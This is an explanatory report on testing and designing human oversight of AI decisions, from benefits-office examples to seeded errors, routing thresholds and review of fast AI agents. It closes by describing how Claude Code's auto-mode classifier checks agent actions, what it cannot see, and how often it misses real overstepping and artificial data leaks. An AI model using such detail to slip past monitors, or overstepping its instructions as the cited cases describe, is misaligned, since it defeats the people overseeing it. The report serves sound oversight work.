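More detailed logs also put reviewers under closer surveillance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that such logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logging conflicts with the data protection principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but they don't resolve the conflict.

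In the benefits office, a record of every click would let a manager rank caseworkers by speed. Caseworkers might then approve faster or leave files open to look thorough, and the recorded times would lose most of their value as evidence. The office could keep individual times from line managers, release them only for a specific dispute or audit, and delete them after the appeal period ends.

The claimant needs a different extract from the record. A list of clicks is of little use to her. If the letter gave the income figure the model used, she could compare it with her payslips and see the mistake herself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that several systems produce detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose account or transaction has changed.

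## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch errors?

To find out whether a caseworker would notice a misread payslip, the benefits office has to compare her decisions with answers it already knows. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easier to collect but doesn't make this comparison.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One rejects 30 recommendations, all of them wrong. The other rejects 30 at random without opening a file, and catches one or two errors. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent, but the first catches 60 per cent of the errors and the second about 3 per cent.

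Spain's VioGén system raises the same problem. Police use it to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and the score determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the algorithm is in effect making the decision. The figure may be old, because although the EDPS credits it to an outside audit, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces it to a 2014 study.

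The 95 per cent agreement rate doesn't prove Eticas right, though it may be. If the score is too low for 5 per cent of women, officers who change 5 per cent of scores could be correcting all of those errors. They could also be changing scores at random and correcting about one error in 20. If the score is too low for 20 per cent of women, they can correct at most a quarter of the errors.

A single case can show that reviewers missed a dangerous error, but not what share of errors they miss. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted an algorithm's low risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

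According to the audit reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. The algorithm presumably doesn't become more accurate when officers are busy, so they were probably letting through some scores they would otherwise have raised.

Spain could learn more by comparing how often women were attacked again when officers kept their risk scores and when officers raised them. The comparison could still mislead, because extra protection may prevent an attack and make a justified increase look unnecessary.

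### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer's override rate depends both on how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and on how much evidence she needs before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two factors.

The calculation starts with two rates:

- The catch rate, H, is the number of wrong outputs she rejects divided by all the wrong outputs.
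- The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of right outputs she rejects divided by all the right outputs.

Her sensitivity, called d-prime, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. In the standard model, right and wrong outputs each produce a bell curve of apparent wrongness. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d-prime as the distance between the middles of the two curves. At zero the curves coincide, and the reviewer can't tell right from wrong at all.

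Her threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that she leans towards approving, and a negative one that she leans towards objecting.

| | Careful caseworker | Random caseworker, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | About 3.5 | 0 |
| Threshold (c) | About 1.5 | About 1.9 |

The careful caseworker raised no false alarms, which would make her d-prime infinite. The table therefore uses a correction from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Her catch rate becomes 30.5/51 and her false-alarm rate 0.5/951.

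Real figures are seldom this complete. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and in ordinary use people reject 3 per cent of permission requests. If the testers' false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, their d-prime would be −1.10 − (−1.88), or about 0.8. But the two figures come from different people in different settings, and some of the 3 per cent may be justified objections. The testers' d-prime would be about 1.2 if they had rejected 1 per cent of safe commands, and about 0.2 if they had rejected 10 per cent.

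A d-prime of 0.8 would also limit how much it helps to warn testers to be more suspicious. If they got no better at recognising dangerous commands, they would have to reject about 22 per cent of the safe ones to catch half the dangerous ones. Better information could raise the catch rate without making them reject more safe commands.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives it as

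β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) ÷ (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>).

Here V<sub>CR</sub> is the value of approving a right output, C<sub>FA</sub> the loss from rejecting one, V<sub>H</sub> the value of catching an error and C<sub>M</sub> the loss from missing one. The reviewer should object when what she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

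In the benefits office, 950 recommendations are right and 50 wrong, a ratio of 19. Suppose it costs £20 to object to a right recommendation and £380 to approve a wrong one. Then β* is 19 × 20/380, or 1, so a caseworker should object once the evidence she sees is as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one. Since right recommendations are 19 times as common, the chance of an error at that point is only 5 per cent. Objecting is still justified because approving a wrong recommendation costs 19 times as much as objecting to a right one. If the model improved to five errors in 1,000, β* would rise to about 10. She would then be right to demand much stronger evidence before objecting, and she would catch a smaller share of errors even if she was as perceptive as before.

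*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether a new screen design has moved people's thresholds. An office that redesigns its screens should therefore measure both rates before and after the change.

### Seeded errors at airports

An organisation can calculate what share of errors its reviewers catch only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It can make sure of this by seeding errors, which means placing known mistakes among real cases. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

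Many airports test their baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button and learns at once whether the system planted it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the false image. If not, staff search the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

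In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests, and those with higher scores on the planted images did better.

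But TIP scores were higher than covert-test scores, so a screener who spots 90 per cent of planted images will probably spot fewer than 90 per cent of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many weapons get through. Even comparisons between years are uncertain, because average scores rose over the four years and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the stored images.

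The airport's data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for valid reasons other than weapons, such as oversized bottles, and the system recorded only total rejections, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d-prime. An office that plants errors should also include cases it knows are correct, because otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

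### Planting wrong AI advice

TIP tests whether people can find a dangerous object, but to test oversight of AI, an organisation has to plant a wrong recommendation and check whether the reviewer resists it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where false ratings misled even very experienced radiologists. In another mammography study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, and they looked at the cancers less.

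Reviewers make some mistakes even without AI, so a good test needs a baseline error rate without it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without an AI result. In the later sessions, the researchers supplied sham AI results, 12 of them deliberately wrong. A benefits office could run a similar test on closed claims by showing some caseworkers the AI's recommendation and others only the file.

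The test should record what reviewers do as well as what they notice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A test that recorded only the classifications would have counted those cases as successes.

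### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 errors and its caseworkers catch 20. The estimated catch rate, p, is 40 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error for n planted errors is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.14.

So the true rate for errors like these could plausibly be from 26 to 54 per cent. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many errors, and reducing it to five points would require about 370.

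If each of the five caseworkers saw ten of the 50 errors, the margin of error for one person's score would be about 30 percentage points. The results could give some indication of how well the office catches errors, but almost none of which caseworker is best at it. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to separate stronger from weaker groups. They recommend a stricter standard when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

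The office also has to plant enough errors of each kind that matters, especially the most harmful, because caseworkers may spot nearly every claim filed under the wrong name but hardly any misread payslips.

### Blind re-review and review times

Seeded errors reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. To find others, the office can give a sample of real decisions to a second person who has the full file and enough time but can't see the AI's recommendation or the first decision. The sample must include approvals, because they contain the errors that reviewers missed.

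Suppose that in one day the caseworkers reject 39 recommendations and approve 961. Blind re-review finds that 20 of the rejections were justified and 19 were not, and it finds six errors in a random sample of 200 approvals. At that rate, the 961 approvals contain about 29 errors. The office can therefore estimate, without planting any errors, that the caseworkers caught 20 of about 49 errors, or 41 per cent, and wrongly rejected about 2 per cent of the correct recommendations.

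The estimate is rough because six errors are very few. Allowing only for chance, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 65 per cent. At eight minutes a file, checking the 200 approvals takes nearly 27 hours, almost as much time as all five caseworkers have for reviews in a day. The EDPS suggests sampling high-risk and low-confidence cases more heavily while still covering different groups of people. The office would then have to weight the results, or the harder cases would make its reviewers look worse than they are.

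Agreement between AI systems can't replace the second person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of one language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. On 191 of them, all eight gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. An office that used such agreement as its answer key would count some shared mistakes as correct decisions.

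Review times are easier to collect than results from seeded errors, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* lists both as indicators of whether oversight is real. But an average review time can mislead. A caseworker who spends eight minutes on each of 45 files and approves another 155 almost instantly averages about 108 seconds per file, the same as one who spends 108 seconds on each of the 200.

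The share of cases approved too quickly for anyone to have checked them is more useful, because it sets an upper limit on the catch rate. The caseworker who opens a random 45 of her 200 files can catch, on average, at most 22.5 per cent of the errors that only the files reveal.

### Testing whether an objection takes effect

Gaube and colleagues say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Planted errors mostly test the first two, so a reviewer can catch every one and still have no control if nobody acts on her objections.

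To test the interventions, the benefits office could create a fictional claim, have a caseworker overrule the system's recommendation to refuse it, and see whether the system still produces a refusal letter. It could also follow 100 real cases in which caseworkers overruled the system for a month, and count how many of those decisions the supervisor reversed, how many the payment system failed to apply, and how long the rest took to take effect. In the counterfactual test, a decision to overrule the system counts as a catch only if it changed the outcome in time.

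### Outside audits

An organisation that tests its own reviewers has a reason to plant easy errors. An outside auditor could choose the errors and keep them secret until the test was over. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of the people as well as the software, covering how much operators rely on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system.

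VioGén shows how little an auditor can measure without the organisation's help. Eticas (2024) says it approached Spain's interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament stepped in. It offered to audit the system from the inside, free and in confidence, but the ministry did not act on the offer. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit instead, with the Ana Bella Foundation, using reverse engineering. Of the women it interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 per cent knew their risk score.

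Eticas acknowledges that its sample was not representative. Interviews like these can reveal problems that don't appear in the ministry's own statistics, but they can't show what share of errors officers catch. An auditor would need the automatic score, the officer's final score and what happened afterwards in each case to work that out.

### Objections to seeded errors

Planted errors may look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 X-ray images with a threat item projected into them. They judged that 34 per cent showed visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for such oddities instead of weapons. Only 8 per cent of the images had these problems when the system projected the item onto a bag instead of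 loose things in a tray.

The benefits office could test reviewers with real mistakes instead of invented ones, such as wrongful refusals that claimants had overturned on appeal. These would look realistic, but because somebody eventually found them, they may be easier to spot than errors that nobody has found.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, airports use TIP partly to keep screeners alert. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously shift their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. A short test with many planted errors could therefore overstate how well caseworkers do in an ordinary week. An office can reduce this problem by planting a few errors all year round. The planted errors then become part of the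 control, and caseworkers may catch fewer real errors if the office stops planting them.

A planted error could also harm someone if it affected a real decision. Airports remove the false image and show the bag again, and Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw. The benefits office would need a similar safeguard, so that a planted refusal could never trigger a letter or stop a payment, even if the caseworker and the supervisor both approved it. The office would also have to keep the test cases out of its statistics and the data the supplier uses to train its next model.

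The hardest objection to these tests is that many judgements have no agreed right answer. Caseworkers can check whether a payslip shows £400 or £900, but even experienced ones may disagree about whether a claimant had "good reason" to leave a job. The EDPS gives the example of toxic language, which communities judge differently, and says that operators doing such tasks need criteria for a good decision.

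Leaving disputed cases out of the test makes the results look better. In Yorke's experiment, keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised one configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although its answers had not changed. The benefits office could instead have three experienced people decide each disputed claim separately, then publish how often they agree. If they disagree on a third of the "good reason" cases, the office can't report a catch rate for those cases. It can still check whether the caseworker read the claimant's explanation and applied the office's criteria, and whether similar claimants got similar answers.

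## Which design choices make human review effective?

If tests show that caseworkers miss most misread payslips, the benefits office can change how they judge each case, which cases they judge, or what happens when they object. It can also stop asking them for approval. Each change takes time or money, and strong evidence supports few of them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a case before they can accept a machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such features for AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave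 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Mitchell and colleagues list related designs for AI agents. One is a prompt at a high-stakes moment, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Another offers several courses of action, so the reviewer has to choose one.

Later evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. The EDPS says this order can reduce automation bias, and gives radiology as an example. But in the heart-sound trial, doctors who judged first still gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Judging first may help only when reviewers have good evidence for their own answer. A caseworker who has written down £900 from a payslip can see that the model's £1,400 is wrong, but a doctor with one ambiguous recording has little evidence for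 rejecting the AI's answer.

Recording the reviewer's first answer is useful even when it doesn't protect them from the model's influence, because the office can then see how often reviewers abandoned a correct decision after seeing the model's answer. The main drawback is the time it takes. A caseworker who decides first needs the full eight minutes, so the five of them could do this for only 225 of the day's 1,000 cases.

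### Confidence scores, explanations and other evidence

The EDPS recommends displaying how confident the model is in each recommendation. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system had to state its confidence in its answer.

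The researchers measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. One system used only five different confidence values, and some reported 100 per cent confidence for most of their answers. A caseworker who saw "100 per cent" next to a wrong recommendation would have one more reason to approve it.

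Explanations can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Yet the EDPS cites other research in which explanations reduced overreliance, especially when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had money at stake.

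These results may be compatible. An explanation helps most when checking it takes less work than solving the case from scratch. The explanation "Income above limit" only restates the model's conclusion. If it instead says "Counted £500 from the shop and £900 from the school" and links to each payslip, the caseworker can check it in a few seconds. Even this won't help if the model overlooked a document and the explanation doesn't mention it.

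To check a model's output, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the original payslips or the employer's tax return. Staff in Allegheny County had independent evidence and used it to correct some of their tool's wrong scores.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this evidence often exists but goes unused. The researchers had a language model read the complete records of 95 tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the task failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers judged that an independent check of the unused evidence, or a fresh look at the outside facts, could have addressed most of the failures. They didn't test these checks, and the agents' failure to use the evidence doesn't show that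 people would have used it.

### Making it as easy to reject as to approve

The benefits office highlights the "approve" button and requires caseworkers to fill in a form to reject. It could make the buttons the same size and colour, ask for a short reason for both answers or neither, and add a "hold" button for cases a caseworker can't settle. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can lead operators to accept a decision hastily.

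The Polish advisers rarely made the changes they had to justify, but they also had other reasons not to make them, so we can't tell from their case how much the form alone mattered. An easier "reject" button makes a caseworker more willing to object but no better at recognising errors, so the office should also improve the evidence on her screen.

Another option, raised in the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, is to remove the "approve" button. In the workshops, 12 people with grading experience, in four groups, checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout had prompted a return to "old habits" of grading exams.

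The groups then designed their ideal interfaces on paper. All of them added ways to sort or group the tests so that overseers could focus on important cases, such as students who might fail because of an AI error. Two groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test. The researchers' list of 12 design considerations includes an example screen with a "change grading" button and no "accept" button.

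In Baum and Laux's terms, this turns a gate into a switch. It removes a click that often means nothing, but an unchanged case could then be one that a reviewer checked or one that nobody opened. To tell these apart, the office would have to record which files its caseworkers had read. The workshops collected people's experiences and wishes but didn't test whether the new designs helped anyone find more errors.

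### Three months with a real interface

Some of the same researchers tried out several of these ideas in everyday work (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, October 2026). They followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students on a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

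At first the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it changed anything. In week nine, the researchers let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the comments tutors had made so far.

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their comments mattered, because the comments affected the assistant only during the one rewrite. They also noticed that they had criticised behaviour in one conversation and asked for it in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to set it.

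The study was small, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Its warning about feedback is still useful for the benefits office. A caseworker who reports misread payslips and never hears back has little reason to report the next one. The office could act on each report and tell her what it did.

### Sending people fewer cases

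Reviewers can check each case more carefully if software sends them fewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds. The software accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. In the paper's simulations, extra review brought little benefit beyond a certain point.

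*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) offers a way to choose a single threshold, t, above which the software's output takes effect without review. In slightly simplified notation, the organisation minimises

J(t) = E[A × L<sub>A</sub> + R × (L<sub>H</sub> + λ × C<sub>H</sub>)].

E is the average over all cases. A is 1 if the software's output takes effect automatically, R is 1 if the case goes to a person, and each is 0 otherwise. L<sub>A</sub> is the loss from an automatic decision, L<sub>H</sub> is the loss that remains after human review, C<sub>H</sub> is the cost of that review, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The share of cases sent to people must not exceed B, the largest share the staff can handle. In the benefits office, B is 22.5 per cent.

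The formula includes L<sub>H</sub> because reviewers make mistakes too. L<sub>A</sub> depends on how easily the organisation can undo an error. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a wrong entry in a patient record justifies more review than a mislabelled support ticket, which is easy to fix.

The amount of review also depends on how well the software's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues simulated sending each system's least confident answers to a person. They chose a threshold for each system using half of the 750 cases, then used the other half to check whether they could be statistically confident that at least 76 per cent of the final answers would be right.

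| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to meet the same target. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

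Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of these cases right, but no person reviewed any of them. That assumption is optimistic given how often reviewers in other experiments followed wrong advice. If reviewers got only 75 per cent right, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

The gap between 39.2 and 29.6 per cent is also approximate. Systems that use few confidence values offer few possible thresholds, so some end up with more review than the target requires. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9 per cent review and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9 per cent, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen-3.7-Plus had more informative confidence scores.

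### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Routing cases to reviewers by the model's confidence misses errors that the model makes confidently. The claimant with two jobs scored 76, just outside the band the manager had marked for a full check.

A routing rule can also fail altogether without affecting the system's overall accuracy. Yorke tested a rule that sends any output with a score below 0.99 to a person, using eight configurations of one language model. All eight were between 68 and 71 per cent accurate, but the share of outputs the rule flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41 per cent.

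In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36 per cent of outputs, and those it did not flag were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent overall. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent, and accuracy among the rest was almost unchanged. The program may have taken the confidence score from a point before the model's final answer, in which case the score did not measure confidence in that answer. A public body could easily make the same mistake and believe that people were checking the doubtful cases.

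Some tools give no confidence score, and *The Checking Problem* (2026) points out that reviewers then have nothing to sort by. The benefits office could instead sort claims by facts such as whether the claimant has two jobs or might lose her home.

Whatever rule it uses, the office should also check a random sample of the cases that the rule leaves out. Suppose it sends 150 cases a day for a full check, and these contain 20 of the 50 errors. The caseworkers have ten hours left, enough to check 75 of the other 850 cases. Those 75 would contain between two and three errors on average, bringing the total to about 23 a day, twice as many as in 225 cases picked at random. Over 20 working days, the sample would include about 53 errors that the routing rule had missed, enough for the office to notice that many involved people with two jobs.

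*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, supports reviewing unflagged cases as well as those the AI flags. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could have detected, instead of 80 per cent, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when they also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases.

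The EDPS notes that sampling usually happens after decisions take effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. The office can deal with the first problem by choosing the sample before letters go out. It also needs a reliable reviewer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one human verdict per case generally can't establish a system's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable that human is.

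### Time, authority and practice

Better screens and routing won't help much if the office still expects each caseworker to handle 200 cases a day. The office could instead base the workload on the time available, so that the software stops sending a caseworker files for full review after the 45th that day. Claims would then wait when there were too few staff. The delay harms claimants, but a growing queue lets managers see a staff shortage that hurried approvals would hide.

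Reviewers also need a way to stop more than one case at a time. For example, an office could let any caseworker hold a payment, and require the manager to suspend the model's recommendations for everyone with two jobs after five confirmed payslip errors in a week. Managers may be more willing to use a partial suspension because it is less disruptive than switching off the whole model. The office would need enough trained people to decide the affected claims by hand.

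Reviewers who object also need protection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and not assigning oversight to people who benefit from approvals. The benefits office could judge caseworkers by how well they do on test cases instead of by speed, and accept that some reasonable objections will turn out to be wrong. This protection needn't cover someone who rejects cases without reading them.

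Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the AI. Practice is a plausible remedy for the kind of decline researchers found among colonoscopy doctors, although nobody knows how much is enough. It need not take the benefits office much extra time, because a full check already takes about as long as deciding the claim unaided. The office could hide the recommendation in a tenth of the fully checked cases, then compare it with the reviewer's decision. Training should include examples of the model's failures, since research that the EDPS cites found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias.

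### Institutionalised distrust

Managers who set workloads and thresholds can also make mistakes or have bad incentives. To address this, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on the idea from democratic theory that citizens have better grounds for trusting a government if its institutions guard against incompetent or self-interested officials. Laux proposes designing AI oversight the same way and gives six principles, which the EDPS summarises. The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

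| Principle | What it requires | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A report on why the organisation needs the system and what it expects from it | The office publishes its reasons for using the model, with test results |
| Periodic mandates | Fixed terms or rotation for overseers | A new outside auditor takes over every three years |
| Collective decisions | Several people or bodies take part in oversight | The manager can't change the threshold alone |
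| Limited institutional competence | A narrow mandate for each body | The compliance unit can suspend the model but doesn't run it |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can challenge decisions in court | A claimant can take a refusal to a tribunal |
| Transparency | Disclosure of how oversight works and whether it is genuine or symbolic | The office publishes its catch rate and review times |

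These principles address decisions that a front-line reviewer can't correct, such as the choice of threshold. They rest on an argument about institutions, and some have drawbacks. Rotation can remove an auditor just as she has learned where the model fails, and collective decisions can encourage social loafing.

### When to remove an approval step

An approval step may be worth removing if it still stops few errors when reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority, or if it does more harm than good. With the current screen and some loafing, the supervisor's countersignature stops about one more error each day but blocks about 19 correct recommendations. She would probably do more good by checking a random sample of approvals against the payslips.

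Before removing the countersignature, the office should check whether it serves other purposes. If it deters caseworkers from approving false claims for relatives, the office could keep it for large payments to new accounts. Removing the last meaningful human check from a decision can also bring that decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The right replacement for the sign-off step depends on the errors it was supposed to catch. If the model misreads payslips, the best replacement is to repair the model, because reviewers can't see those errors and more signatures wouldn't stop them. The office could have caseworkers manually decide claims that include two payslips until the repaired model passes its tests.

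A hard limit works better than a caseworker's review when the office can state in advance what must never happen and a program can check it. For example, the software could keep every payment going while a document is missing, however high the model's confidence score. Fatigue doesn't affect the limit as it does a caseworker, but the limit occasionally continues a payment that should have been stopped. Somebody should review those cases and adjust the rule.

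A right of appeal can replace prior approval when the office can fully undo a mistake and the affected person is likely to notice it. It would suit a delayed reimbursement of a few pounds, but not a refusal that could make someone lose her home before anyone hears the appeal. Appeals also miss most overpayments, because people who receive too much money rarely complain. The office might therefore let the software pay straightforward claims, check a sample of them, and have a caseworker decide every refusal.

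For some decisions, the office should not use automated recommendations. One example is whether a claimant had "good reason" to leave her job, if even experienced caseworkers can't agree on the answer. The software could still gather the documents and check the dates, while a caseworker reads the claimant's explanation and decides.

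## How can people oversee AI agents that act faster than anyone can review?

A caseworker can decide some claims by hand, but she can't approve every action that AI agents take on a thousand claims. Suppose the benefits office gives agents its thousand daily claims, and each claim takes 30 actions, such as opening a payslip, querying an employer's records or drafting a letter. The agents then take 30,000 actions a day. The five caseworkers still have 30 hours a day between them, which leaves 3.6 seconds per action.

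In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. They warn that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The cap protects the quality of review, but the organisation loses much of the speed it wanted from the agents.

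The alternative is to set limits in advance and send people only the actions that fall outside them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex, its programming agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

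With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three questions. If the benefits office's agents behaved the same way, its caseworkers would get nine questions a day instead of 2,160 requests. They could spend eight minutes on each question and still have nearly 29 hours left for other checks.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode does a similar job in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In October, the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps.

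Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those changes later. A classifier, which is another AI model, checks almost every other action before it takes effect, including shell commands and anything that reaches the internet.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and a hidden instruction on a web page doesn't reach it directly. A person who reads the agent's confident summary before clicking "approve" has no such protection. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context: if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks one, the classifier can't distinguish a job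 number the agent looked up from one it invented.

Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions must run the command herself or leave auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the task.

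The classifier's first stage makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and its second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider anything the first would have blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
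|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

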